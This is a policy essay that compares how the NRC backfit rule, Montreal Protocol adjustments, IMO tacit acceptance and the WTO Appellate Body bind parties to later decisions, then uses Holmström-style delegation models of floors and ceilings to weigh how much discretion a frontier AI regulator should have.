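For decades, nuclear plant owners have been bound by rulings they could not foresee, and so have governments that joined treaties on ozone, shipping and trade. The nuclear, ozone and shipping regimes still work, but the World Trade Organization's appeals court stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States no longer accepted how it ruled.

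### Nuclear plants and the backfit rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), led by five commissioners appointed by the president, licenses nuclear power plants and can change its requirements after a plant is built. A change to a plant that already has its permit is called a backfit. Backfits can be very expensive, because the owner has already paid for the plant and loses income whenever it shuts down for work.

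eCFR's *Backfitting* gives the current rule, section 50.109 of the NRC's regulations. For newer plants, protection begins when the NRC issues a construction permit or a combined licence to build and operate. From then on, the NRC needs a documented analysis before it imposes a new requirement or a new staff interpretation of an old one. The analysis must show that the change would substantially increase the protection of the public or national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at that plant. Officials consider nine factors, including the risk to the public, workers' exposure to radiation, the cost of downtime and whether the change would make the plant more complicated to run.

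Suppose, with invented figures, that a new valve costs $10 million and reduces the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident by 1 in 100,000. Over the plant's remaining 30 years, the expected benefit is $20 billion × 1/100,000 × 30, or $6 million, so the NRC could not require the valve on this ground. If the valve reduced the yearly chance by 1 in 10,000, the benefit would be $60 million and would justify the cost.

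The NRC can skip this test when a change brings a plant into compliance with its licence or existing rules, when a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or when a decision defines or redefines how much protection is adequate. The NRC must impose any change that adequate protection requires, regardless of cost, and in an emergency it can act first and write the justification afterwards.

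The NRC tightened the rule in 1985 because an older version had failed. The 1970 version allowed backfits that gave "substantial additional protection" but did not explain how officials should decide whether a backfit did so. *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reported that regulators had formally invoked that version only once. In 1973 the NRC's predecessor ordered new protection systems at the Indian Point 1 plant near New York, and the owner closed the plant instead of installing them.

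Most other changes came about less formally. Staff reviewing an application for an operating licence would ask whether the plant needed some extra safety measure, and the utility usually added it because waiting for a formal answer would have cost more. Two utilities installed instruments costing about $100,000 per plant to measure a chemical, and the agency later decided that accidents involving the chemical were not a significant risk to the public. GAO examined 29 backfits in detail and traced 22 to officially optional staff documents and seven to new or revised regulations. The NRC's senior staff officer said the agency had as many as 87 ways to pass new requirements to utilities.

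A presidential survey of 41 plants estimated that backfits had cost an average of $55 million per plant by the end of 1982. Nobody had made a comparable estimate of the benefits, and some changes did harm. The NRC found that one new testing requirement had made emergency diesel generators less reliable. In 1981 it also concluded that the pace of new requirements had become a potential safety problem, because utilities were putting off major maintenance to keep up.

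A limit on formal rulings alone would not have stopped this hold-up through delay. The current rule therefore also covers staff interpretations, and it bars the NRC from withholding a licensing action while the agency completes a backfit analysis.

The old rule also had critics who thought it too weak. The commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island complained that the rule had not required regulators to consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, later sued over the 1985 version, arguing that the NRC should never weigh costs when deciding on backfits. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the NRC must set and enforce the level of adequate protection without regard to cost, but may weigh costs when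 it asks for more than that. The court struck down the 1985 rule because the NRC's explanation suggested that costs could influence a new interpretation of "adequate". The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the court upheld the new version, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

In ordinary years, the exceptions have not made the backfit rule ineffective. The NRC's *Final Regulations and Orders Directed to Nuclear Power Reactors* covers 34 rules and four orders that the agency issued from 2010 to 2014 without a full backfit analysis. Most of the rules set fees, made corrections or offered plants voluntary options, and only one included a change that the NRC justified on grounds of adequate protection.

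The four orders came after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and three of them relied at least partly on adequate protection. The other, for better instruments in spent fuel pools, apparently fitted no exception to the backfit rule, so the commissioners exempted it from the rule altogether and called it "highly exceptional". The NRC could respond to a new danger within a year partly because it was willing to set aside its own rule, which would have been harder to do if the limit had been written into a statute.

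The agency has also overruled its own staff. NRC slides from the time describe a dispute over safety valves at Exelon's Byron and Braidwood plants, in which staff used the compliance exception to avoid a cost analysis and a senior official upheld their decision. Exelon appealed again, and the NRC's executive director ruled in its favour in September 2016, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2016).

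The word "adequate" still leaves the commissioners a great deal of discretion. In 2019 they had to decide whether plants must protect their new emergency equipment against updated estimates of floods and earthquakes. The majority left out that requirement, along with proposed requirements on staffing, training and drills. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2019) explains that the majority omitted the staffing, training and drill requirements because it found that the 2012 orders already gave adequate protection and that nothing showed adding them to the rule would substantially increase safety. Two of the five commissioners dissented (World Nuclear News, *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons*). One of them, Jeff Baran, objected in a letter published by the NRC (2019) that the commissioners had repeatedly and unanimously found the updated standards necessary for adequate protection,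 and that plants could now rely on decades-old flood estimates.

The change mattered because, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation*, flood reviews had found that roughly two-thirds of US plants faced hazards beyond their original design. The majority could reply that the NRC was still reviewing each site and could modify, suspend or revoke a licence. But a plant owner reading the rule in 2018 could not have predicted the outcome, because it depended on how three commissioners interpreted one word.

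Owners have preferred this rule to its predecessor, and an association of power companies joined the 1987 case to defend it. But the rule did not revive investment in new plants. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a May 2025 executive order, says that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. The order blames the NRC, although high construction costs and cheap natural gas also deterred investors. It told the agency to set stringent thresholds for requiring changes to a design once construction has begun. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a modest step, giving up its power to change a certified design just to make reactors more standardised, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

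### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its first version required developed countries to halve their consumption of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the late 1990s and freeze their consumption of three halons, chemicals used to put out fires. The negotiators expected the science to change, so they let the parties tighten these limits later without a new treaty.

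Such a change is called an adjustment. Expert panels review the science, technology and economics at least every four years. A proposal must reach governments six months before the meeting that decides on it, and the parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment. Under the original text, that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest users a collective veto. The London Amendment of 1990, as published by UNEP, replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries covered by the protocol's Article 5 and among all other parties.

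Suppose 60 of the developing countries and 40 other parties vote on an adjustment. It needs 67 votes, including at least 31 from the developing countries and 21 from the others, so neither group can impose a limit on the other. It would pass with 46 developing countries and 21 others in favour, but it would fail with all 60 developing countries and only 20 others.

An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the United Nations sends out the decision (article quoted in Parties to the Montreal Protocol, *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*). Governments don't have to ratify an adjustment, and they can't opt out of one without leaving the whole protocol, which requires a year's notice.

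Companies become subject to later decisions under the Montreal Protocol through national law. The US Clean Air Act defines the protocol to include later adjustments, and it requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its schedule when the parties tighten theirs. An American chemical company in 1991 was therefore exposed to future cuts that Congress had not seen. The D.C. Circuit limited this exposure in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), holding that a different kind of decision by the parties, on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, was not law that American courts could enforce. The judges thought that treating it as law would raise serious constitutional questions about delegation.

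The parties to the Montreal Protocol have repeatedly used their power to adjust its limits, almost always to make them stricter. They adopted the first set, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, in London on 29 June 1990, and it took effect on 7 March 1991. It replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties brought the deadline forward from 2000 to 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes the Copenhagen adjustments as binding on all parties.

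Some changes were much smaller. Each developed country had a cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a less harmful substitute for CFCs. The cap was the country's 1989 HCFC consumption plus 3.1% of its 1989 CFC consumption. In *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, the parties lowered the percentage to 2.8%. For a country that had consumed 100,000 tonnes of CFCs and 1,000 tonnes of HCFCs, weighted by the damage they do, the cap fell from 4,100 tonnes to 3,800. The parties agreed this in December 1995, and it applied from 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). In 2007 they brought the final HCFC phase-out forward by ten years.

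Adding a new chemical instead requires an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. The adjustments agreed in London in 1990 took effect in about eight months, while the amendment agreed there, which added chemicals such as carbon tetrachloride, took more than two years. The slower procedure protects governments from obligations they did not accept when they joined. A country that joined the protocol in 1987 had accepted that the limits on CFCs might become stricter, but it had not agreed to limit any other chemical the parties might later name, perhaps one that its industries depended on and could not replace. In 2016 the parties used an amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do not damage the ozone layer, and the United States ratified it only in 2022.

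Every member state of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus without needing the vote. The voting rule probably helped, because a government that knew it could be outvoted had reason to bargain. But it also helped that chemical companies found substitutes quickly, that developing countries had extra time and a fund to help them pay, and that parties restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

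### Tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization

Governments agree ship safety rules through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), mainly in the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments that had no objection often took years to complete their formal acceptance, and none of the amendments adopted from 1966 onwards received enough acceptances.

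The 1974 version reversed the default for the technical rules. A committee of the parties can adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, if at least a third of all parties attend. The amendment then counts as accepted after two years unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's tonnage. The committee can shorten the two-year period to as little as one year. An accepted amendment takes effect six months later.

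With 168 parties, 57 would have to object. The tonnage test gives extra weight to countries with large ship registries, such as Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, because they would have to make their shipowners comply.

Under this arrangement, called tacit acceptance, amendments that had been stuck indefinitely could take effect in as little as 18 months. After the attacks of September 2001, governments wrote a security code for ships and ports, adopted it in December 2002 and had it in force by July 2004. The IMO later decided that this pace could be too fast for shipowners, so it now brings most SOLAS amendments into force at four-year intervals, with an exception for urgent ones. This lets owners and shipyards prepare for several changes together.

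SOLAS also protects dissenters and past investment. A government that objects to an amendment in time is not bound by it, even if it takes effect for everyone else. This may not help its shipowners much, because other countries can still refuse entry to ships that don't meet the newer standard. Unless an amendment provides otherwise, changes to the structure of ships apply only to ships whose construction begins after it takes effect. The owner of a half-built ship therefore has roughly the protection that an AI developer would want for a training run already under way when a new rule takes effect.

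Governments disagreed much more when the IMO moved from technical safety to the cost of climate policy. In April 2025 they voted 63 to 16 to approve a draft scheme that would charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions above set limits. The United States threatened governments that supported the scheme with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. In October, governments voted 57 to 49 to delay the decision on adoption by a year. Tacit acceptance gives opponents good reason to fight before adoption, because blocking the scheme afterwards would take objections from a third of the parties or from parties with half of the world's shipping tonnage.

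### The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body

Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it, because the ruling needed everyone's consent. The agreement that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed this by making a ruling binding unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. Either side could first appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body. Three of its seven members, who served four-year terms, heard each case. If the loser did not change its policy, the WTO could authorise the winner to retaliate with trade sanctions.

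The agreement limited the Appellate Body on paper. Its rulings could not "add to or diminish" members' rights and obligations, and it had to decide an appeal within 90 days. WTO members could also correct its reading of a treaty by adopting their own interpretation with a three-quarters majority, but they never did.

The longest dispute was about "zeroing", a way of calculating whether a foreign company is dumping goods, meaning selling them abroad too cheaply. Suppose the fair price is $100, and a company exports one item at $90 and another at $110. On average it is not dumping. But US officials counted the first sale as $10 too low and counted the $10 excess on the second as zero. That produced a dumping margin of $10 on $200 of exports, so they could set a 5% import duty.

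The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. The United States argued that no WTO agreement banned it, and that the agreement on dumping requires judges to accept a national authority's reading if the text permits more than one. It believed the Appellate Body had written a new rule that American negotiators never accepted. It also complained that the body missed the 90-day deadline, reviewed questions of fact, treated its earlier rulings as precedents and let members finish cases after their terms had ended.

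Any government could block an appointment to the Appellate Body, because new members needed the consent of all of them. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of a member because it objected to his rulings. The Trump administration blocked all appointments from 2017, and the Biden administration continued to do so. Two of the last three members finished their terms in December 2019, leaving too few to hear an appeal. A government that loses a case can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that cannot be heard.

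Defenders of the Appellate Body reply that negotiators often left treaties vague because they could not agree, and that judges who must decide every case have to settle what the words mean. Following earlier rulings made trade law more predictable, which was one of the system's stated aims. Appeals had also become longer and more complicated, and blocking appointments made the delays worse. The United States benefited from the system too, since it had won most of the cases it brought. In late 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a decision that restated the deadline and the ban on adding obligations. American officials rejected it, arguing that repeating rules the body had already ignored would achieve nothing.

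The defenders are right that no court can avoid interpretation, and a losing party will often call an unwelcome interpretation new law. But the American complaint identified a real defect. The Appellate Body decided for itself whether it had gone too far, and a government that disagreed had no realistic way to overturn a ruling. Its only remedy was to stop the whole court from working, even if it would have accepted a milder one.

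Many governments still wanted binding appeals, and in 2020 the European Union, China and others set up a substitute among themselves, using arbitrators. The breakdown therefore shows that one powerful member had stopped accepting the rulings, and that the design allowed it to shut down the original appeals system for everyone else.

### What went with lasting acceptance

| | Time before a decision binds | Effect on existing investment | What an objector can do |
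|---|---|---|---|
| Backfit rule | Varies; immediate in an emergency | The NRC must justify the cost, except under the exceptions | Appeal within the agency or go to court |
| Montreal Protocol | Normally six months from notice | Adjustments can reduce existing production | Leave the whole protocol |
| IMO (SOLAS) | At least 18 months | Structural rules normally cover only new ships | Opt out, or block with enough others |
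| WTO Appellate Body | Weeks for a ruling, often a year or more to comply | Governments must change existing policies | Block appointments |

The regimes that lasted usually treated tightening an existing duty differently from adding a new kind. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on listed chemicals quickly but need ratification to add one. SOLAS uses tacit acceptance for technical rules but requires formal acceptance for changes to the treaty's main articles. The WTO agreement set a similar limit by forbidding rulings that added obligations, but only the Appellate Body could enforce that limit.

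These arrangements also gave losing parties options other than destroying the system. Exelon could appeal one backfit without challenging the NRC's power to impose others. A government that lost an IMO vote on an amendment could opt out of it and still take part in the next one. The Montreal Protocol had no opt-out, but its parties made the decisions themselves and could bargain over dates and exemptions.

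Protection for past investment seems less essential. The backfit rule and SOLAS both provide it, but the Montreal Protocol allowed the parties to close down whole product lines. Companies had several years to prepare, and many could sell the substitutes.

Four well-known cases can't prove that any of these features causes acceptance. They aren't a random sample, and successful regimes are easier to find because they still exist. Governments may also delegate more readily where they already agree, in which case acceptance would explain the design instead of resulting from it. The ozone treaty had cheap substitutes as well as a good voting rule, and comparing four regimes can't separate their effects. The WTO differed from the others in several ways at once, since it settled disputes between trading rivals, used judges and gave each member a veto over appointments. The cases are better evidence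 of how a design can fail. They show, for instance, that officials can impose burdens through informal pressure, and that a limit may be useless if only the body it restrains can enforce it.

### How frontier AI differs

Developers voting on their own safety rules could not claim to represent citizens, as governments can when they vote on limits for ships or chemicals. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so two or three might also control the result. The nuclear case, in which a public agency binds private companies that have no vote, is therefore the closest precedent of the four.

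AI also changes too quickly for some of these procedures. A rule that took 18 months to bind, as under SOLAS, would come too late for a training run under way when it was adopted, and probably for the next one or two. But the same speed makes it less risky to exempt existing products from new rules. Exempting a reactor from a new standard can leave the public exposed for 40 years, while a developer may replace a model within a year. This doesn't apply to a model whose weights are public, since people can go on using it indefinitely.

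The hardest difference to deal with is that nobody has a good unit for measuring catastrophic risk from AI. Chemists can compare the damage that a tonne of each chemical does to the ozone layer (halon 1301 does about ten times as much as CFC-11), so governments could argue about percentages and dates while agreeing on what they were counting. In the valve example, changing the estimated reduction in risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 reversed the decision, and experts on AI can disagree by much more than a factor of ten. A regulator that had to pass the backfit rule's cost test for every new AI standard might almost never be able to act, or might be able to justify nearly anything by choosing its estimate. Most of the important rulings would then have to rest on something like the adequate-protection exception, and the 2019 dispute showed how much that exception depends on who decides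 what is adequate.

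## How much discretion to give a regulator

The commissioners who decided in 2019 what counted as adequate protection knew far more about reactors than Congress did, but they may have had different goals. Any legislature that delegates takes the same risk. Economists have a simple model of this problem that gives a rough answer to how much freedom a regulator should have, and whether the law should limit that freedom from above, from below or not at all.

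The economist Bengt Holmström posed the problem in 1977 and returned to it in *On The Theory of Delegation*. Someone who lacks information lets a better-informed party with somewhat different aims decide. Payments can't correct the difference in aims, so the less-informed party can only fix in advance which decisions are allowed. This describes a legislature and a regulator fairly well, since Congress doesn't pay officials according to how good their rulings are.

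### A regulator that is too strict

Suppose a single number describes how strict a safety standard is. When the legislature votes, it knows only that the right level for future models will lie between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. The regulator will later observe the right level, but it always prefers a standard 0.2 stricter than that. The regulator can set a standard above 1, although that is never right. The loss from a wrong standard is the square of the error, so an error of 0.4 is four times as bad as an error of 0.2.

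If the legislature writes the standard itself, its best choice is 0.5, the middle of the range, which gives an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. In general, a fixed rule in the middle of a range of width w has an average squared error of w²/12.

If the legislature instead gives the regulator full discretion, every standard is 0.2 too strict and the loss is always 0.2², or 0.040. Although the regulator has the wrong aims, it does twice as well as the legislature because it knows the facts.

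A ceiling does better than either. Let the regulator choose any level up to c. It gets its own way until the level it wants reaches c, which happens when the right level is c − 0.2. For every right level from there up to 1, the standard is simply c. The legislature wants that one number to suit the whole band, so it should put c in the middle of the band:

c = (c − 0.2 + 1) / 2

2c = c + 0.8

c = 0.8

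With a bias of b instead of 0.2, the same steps give c = 1 − b.

Under a ceiling of 0.8, the regulator can set the standard it prefers when the right level is below 0.6. This happens three fifths of the time, and the loss is 0.040. In the other two fifths, the standard is 0.8, the middle of the range from 0.6 to 1 where the right level lies, so the average loss is 0.4²/12, or 0.013. The overall average loss is 0.6 × 0.040 + 0.4 × 0.013, or 0.029.

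The ceiling also helps the developer by lowering its worst case from 1.2 to 0.8. The developer would probably prefer an even lower ceiling, but the legislature would lose 0.040 with a ceiling of 0.6, as much as with no ceiling.

| Regulator's bias | Loss from fixed rule | Loss from full discretion | Best ceiling | Loss with that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
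| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

The loss under full discretion is b², so a fixed rule, with a loss of 1/12, does better once the bias exceeds about 0.29. But discretion under a ceiling still beats the fixed rule until the bias reaches 0.5, when the ceiling has fallen to 0.5 and the regulator has no real choice left. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the same limit for this example. In the model, a bias of 0.3 or 0.4 justifies a tighter ceiling, and only a bias of half the whole range justifies having Congress write the rule itself, which people who distrust an agency often favor.

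The case for a ceiling doesn't depend on every level being equally likely. *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) found that a simple threshold is best under any smooth distribution when the bias is small. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gave conditions under which the law should allow one unbroken range of decisions, and showed that these hold when the two parties' aims are close enough. The result can fail if the bias changes sharply with the facts, for instance if officials become far stricter than the legislature would like as the danger grows. Ball and Gao credit *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) with showing that it may then be best to allow only two decisions.

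### A regulator that is too lax

A regulator that prefers a standard 0.2 weaker than the right one needs a floor. The arithmetic is the same in reverse, so the best floor is 0.2 and the loss is again 0.029. In this model, the floor changes the regulator's choice only in milder cases, where the right level is below 0.4, so it doesn't protect the public against the worst dangers. If the right level is 0.9, for example, the regulator chooses 0.7 with or without the floor.

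The same reasoning applies when a company makes the decision. *Regulating a Monopolist With Uncertain Costs Without Transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013) studies a monopolist that knows its own costs better than its regulator does, and finds conditions under which the best regulation is a cap on its price. The limit is a ceiling because a monopolist wants prices that are too high. A developer choosing its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, as the state laws allow, probably wants them too loose, so it should face a minimum level of strictness. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements would set one, if they turn out to bind developers.

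A statute can also set both a lower and an upper limit. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) gives the example of farm price supports, which Congress might let an agency set between 60% and 90% of "parity", a benchmark price based on farmers' past purchasing power.

### Why uncertainty favours discretion

Now suppose AI is harder to predict and the right level could be anywhere from 0 to 2. The best fixed rule, 1, has a loss of 2²/12, or 0.333, four times as much as before. Full discretion still has a loss of only 0.040, because the regulator sees the right level however wide the range is. The best ceiling, 1.8, reduces the loss to 0.035. A fixed rule now beats full discretion only if the bias is above about 0.58.

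This is the formal version of the argument that fast-changing technology calls for delegation. But a ceiling can become too low as the technology changes. If the legislature wrote its ceiling of 0.8 when it expected a range of 0 to 1, and the range then doubled, the average loss would be 0.301, more than seven times the loss with no ceiling and almost as large as the loss under the best fixed rule. A floor stays correct if the range only stretches upward, but a floor of 0.2 has no effect if mild cases disappear and the range becomes 1 to 2. One response is a floor that rises over time, as in the blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

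American legislators seem to behave roughly as the legislators in the model do. Epstein and O'Halloran examined 257 major federal laws passed from 1947 to 1992. They scored each law by taking the share of its main provisions that gave officials some choice, then reducing it according to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, such as deadlines, appeals and reporting duties. A law with half its provisions delegated and 7 of the 14 constraints would score 25%. The average score was 18%. Scores were higher in complex policy areas, and about 4 percentage points lower when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency.

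Their measure of complexity is rough because it relies mainly on how many hearings a committee held, and committees also hold hearings on subjects that are controversial but not complex. Still, the two findings have opposite implications for frontier AI. The subject is complex, but from January 2027 a Democratic Congress will write laws for a Republican administration to carry out.

Epstein and O'Halloran contrast airline safety, which Congress readily delegates, with tax law, which it writes in detail. Regulating airline safety takes expertise, and legislators get blame for crashes but little credit for safe flights. Nearly everyone wants fewer accidents, and failures are easy to see. Regulating frontier AI takes at least as much expertise, and legislators would face a similar balance of blame and credit. But politicians disagree much more about how cautious to be, and a regulator could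 fail for years before an accident revealed it.

### A regulator that cannot measure the risk

The model's most generous assumption is that the regulator always observes the right level. If it sometimes knows no more than the legislature, then in those cases it guesses 0.5, adds its bias and chooses 0.7. Its average loss in those cases is 0.083 + 0.040, or 0.123, which is worse than under the fixed rule. Full discretion therefore beats the fixed rule only if the regulator observes the right level at least 48% of the time. If it does so half the time, the best ceiling falls from 0.8 to about 0.57.

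Rapid change justifies discretion only if the regulator can keep up with it. If officials understand new models no better than legislators do, a wider range of possible dangers raises the loss from every kind of law, and delegation adds the loss from the regulator's bias. For an agency with few staff and weak tests, the theory supports a narrow mandate that widens as the agency's expertise grows.

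But a narrow mandate can also keep a regulator ignorant. In Ball and Gao's model, the regulator has to work to learn the right level of regulation, and it has little reason to do so if it can't act on what it learns. The legislature should therefore set the ceiling somewhat higher than it would for a regulator that already knew the facts. For a bias of up to 0.25, it should also forbid a band of decisions around the one an ignorant regulator would choose. In an AI law, that might mean allowing only light reporting or full outside testing, so that an official who hadn't done the research couldn't choose a compromise between them.

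The forbidden band seems a poor idea for catastrophic risks. It motivates officials by making an uninformed decision worse, which helps only if effort reliably produces knowledge. Where nobody yet knows how to test for a danger, officials could work hard, learn nothing and still have to choose between two bad options. The more modest lesson, that officials investigate harder when their findings matter, is easier to apply. It is a reason not to limit an evaluator to making recommendations, although publishing the recommendations would give them some weight.

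### Bias that changes with elections

Legislators may not know which way a future regulator will lean. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.2 too strict or 0.2 too lax. The best law then has a floor of 0.2 and a ceiling of 0.8, and the average loss is still 0.029. Each limit constrains only one type of regulator, because the strict one never wants to go below 0.2 and the lax one never wants to go above 0.8. So in the model, a legislature that can't agree on which danger is greater can set both limits without increasing the loss.

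*On the Optimal Allocation of Policy-Making* (Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet, 2024) studies a more general version, in which two parties take turns in power and each appoints officials who share its views. It also finds that the best mandate has a floor and a ceiling. The permitted range narrows as the parties move apart, until only one policy is allowed. In the example, that happens when each party is 0.5 away from the right level.

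The limits only partly protect a developer from the effects of elections. If the right level is 0.9, the strict regulator chooses 0.8 and the lax one 0.7, so a change of government matters little. But if the right level is 0.5, they choose 0.7 and 0.3, as they would with no limits. A developer whose model posed a middling risk would still face a large change in the level if the government changed halfway through a training run.

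Dovis and colleagues also compared an agency with a legislature in which the ruling party can depart from preset policies only if the other party agrees. They favour the legislature when the parties disagree but, taken together, are not far from what the public wants, because bargaining then pulls policy toward the middle. They favour an agency when politicians in general are biased, because courts can hold an agency to a narrow mandate. Their analysis implies that the usual case for agencies, that they respond faster, is mistaken, but it assumes that both parties see every new development at once and can strike a bargain immediately. Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law by December 2026, so this part of their argument carries little weight for AI.

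### Harm that cannot be undone

The squared error penalizes a standard equally for being too weak or too strict, although the harm from a weak standard can be harder to reverse. A developer can release a model after a needless delay, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, and some accidents would kill people.

Suppose that a standard that is too weak does four times as much harm as one that is too strict by the same amount, and that the regulator's preferences don't change. The best ceiling for the strict regulator rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the best floor for the lax one rises from 0.2 to 0.4. More generally, if weak standards are k times as harmful, the best ceiling is 1 − b/√k. If k were 100, the ceiling would be 0.98, which would hardly restrain the regulator.

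A ceiling takes effect when the danger is greatest, so the more lopsided the harm, the less a legislature should rely on one. A law can still restrain officials in an emergency by limiting how long an order lasts rather than how strict it is. The result depends heavily on k, and people who disagree about AI risk would choose very different values for it.

### Evidence that developers control

Suppose next that a developer presents its test results so that the danger looks 0.3 lower than it is, and the strict regulator believes them. The regulator adds its usual 0.2 and sets the standard 0.1 below the right level. A legislature that had studied the officials carefully and imposed a ceiling would have guarded against a standard that was too strict, when the actual standard was too lax.

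Officials would presumably learn to discount such evidence, but that would also hurt honest developers. Melumad and Shibano found that if the two sides disagree enough, a channel through which the informed party can report what it knows helps the decision maker but harms the informed party. Earlier research had suggested that both sides would welcome such a channel. A developer that thinks its regulator is far too strict may therefore have good reason to resist disclosure, even where disclosure would improve the rules. This supports requiring companies to report and giving evaluators their own access to models, rather than relying on what companies volunteer.

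### Why central banks are an easier case

Central banks are the best-known application of the theory. A central bank has private information about the economy, so it needs freedom to react. But it is also tempted to promise low inflation and then, once workers and companies have agreed wages and prices, to stimulate the economy with more inflation than they expected. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) looks for the best rule in a much more complicated model than the one above, in which the bank makes decisions repeatedly. In this model, the best rule is a legal cap on inflation, with freedom below it. The stronger the temptation relative to the value of the bank's private information, the less discretion the bank should have, and in extreme cases it should have none.

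The hold-up problem in AI is similar, because officials are tempted to demand more of a developer once it has paid for its training run. A cap on the burden they can add after training begins would protect developers roughly as an inflation cap protects people who have signed wage contracts.

A central bank is predictably tempted to allow too much inflation, whereas an AI regulator could be either too strict or too lenient. Inflation is also a single published number, so anyone can check whether the bank has exceeded its cap, but no such number exists for safety standards. A legislature can cap countable things, such as days of delay or the cost of compliance, but these only partly reflect how strict a rule is.

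### Floors and ceilings in real proposals

The nuclear backfit rule comes close to the two-sided mandate in the model. The NRC must require whatever is needed for adequate protection, which sets a floor. It can normally require more only when the benefit justifies the cost, which sets a ceiling. Neither limit is a fixed number, so neither goes out of date when reactors change, but this flexibility means someone has to estimate the benefit.

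OpenAI's June blueprint would set the ceiling on blocking a release at zero. In the model, that makes sense only if the regulator is extremely biased or learns very little that the legislature didn't already know. The second condition might describe a new agency in its first year. A permanent ceiling of zero is harder to defend, since OpenAI expects CAISI to gain staff and skill. Anthropic's list of violations restricts the grounds on which an agency may act but leaves the severity of its response more open. The model's single scale from 0 to 1 can't represent that difference.

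The dispute over state law is also about whether the federal standard should be a floor or a ceiling. It would be a ceiling on what states could demand if Congress displaced every state law on frontier safety, and a floor if Congress displaced only the weaker ones, as Trahan now proposes. In the model, a floor is better if states are more likely to be too lax than too strict, but the model leaves out the cost to developers of following several sets of rules.

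The model's largest omission is procedure. More than half of the laws that Epstein and O'Halloran studied required reports, half contained time limits and about a quarter created an appeal. The model includes none of these because it treats the regulator's bias as fixed. But written reasons and the prospect of an appeal make favouritism harder, so they may reduce the bias. If they cut it from 0.2 to 0.1, the loss under full discretion would fall from 0.040 to 0.010, a bigger improvement than the best ceiling achieves.

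In the model, the legislature's aims also count as the right ones, though Epstein and O'Halloran assume that legislators mainly want to be re-elected. The model includes no developer with money at stake, so a standard of 0.7 causes the same loss whether the regulator announces it a year before training or halfway through. The model can therefore help a legislature decide how strict a regulator may be, but not how much notice the regulator should have to give.

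## Safety standards that can be revised without a new law

A legislature can control how standards change as well as how strict they may be. A developer that starts training a model in February wants to know which of its duties officials could change by June, and whether those duties could become stricter or looser.

### Principles and detailed rules

A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues compared the two approaches for frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). Drivers know in advance whether they are obeying a rule, and the police can check easily, but whoever writes the rule has to know the right speed. Writing a principle takes less knowledge, and the principle goes out of date more slowly, but drivers may not learn what counted as reasonable until a court decides.

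The choice matters for securing model weights, because a thief who copies them gets the model for a fraction of its training cost and can bypass its safeguards. The same duty could take either form:

| | Principle | Detailed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "A developer shall protect its model weights against the attackers likely to target them." | "Servers holding model weights shall send out no more than 20 gigabytes a day." |
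| What the developer works out | Who the attackers are and which defences would stop them | Whether its servers stay under the limit |
| How officials check | They review and test the defences, then judge whether they are adequate | They read the network logs |

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's weights fill 2,000 gigabytes and that, under the rule, a thief inside the network needs 100 days to send them out. If engineers learn to compress the file to a quarter of its size, the thief needs only 25 days, even though the developer still obeys the rule. Under the principle, the developer would have to respond to the compression method without waiting for an amendment. But a developer that wanted to save money could argue that 25 days was still long enough, and officials would have to show that it wasn't before they could penalise the developer.

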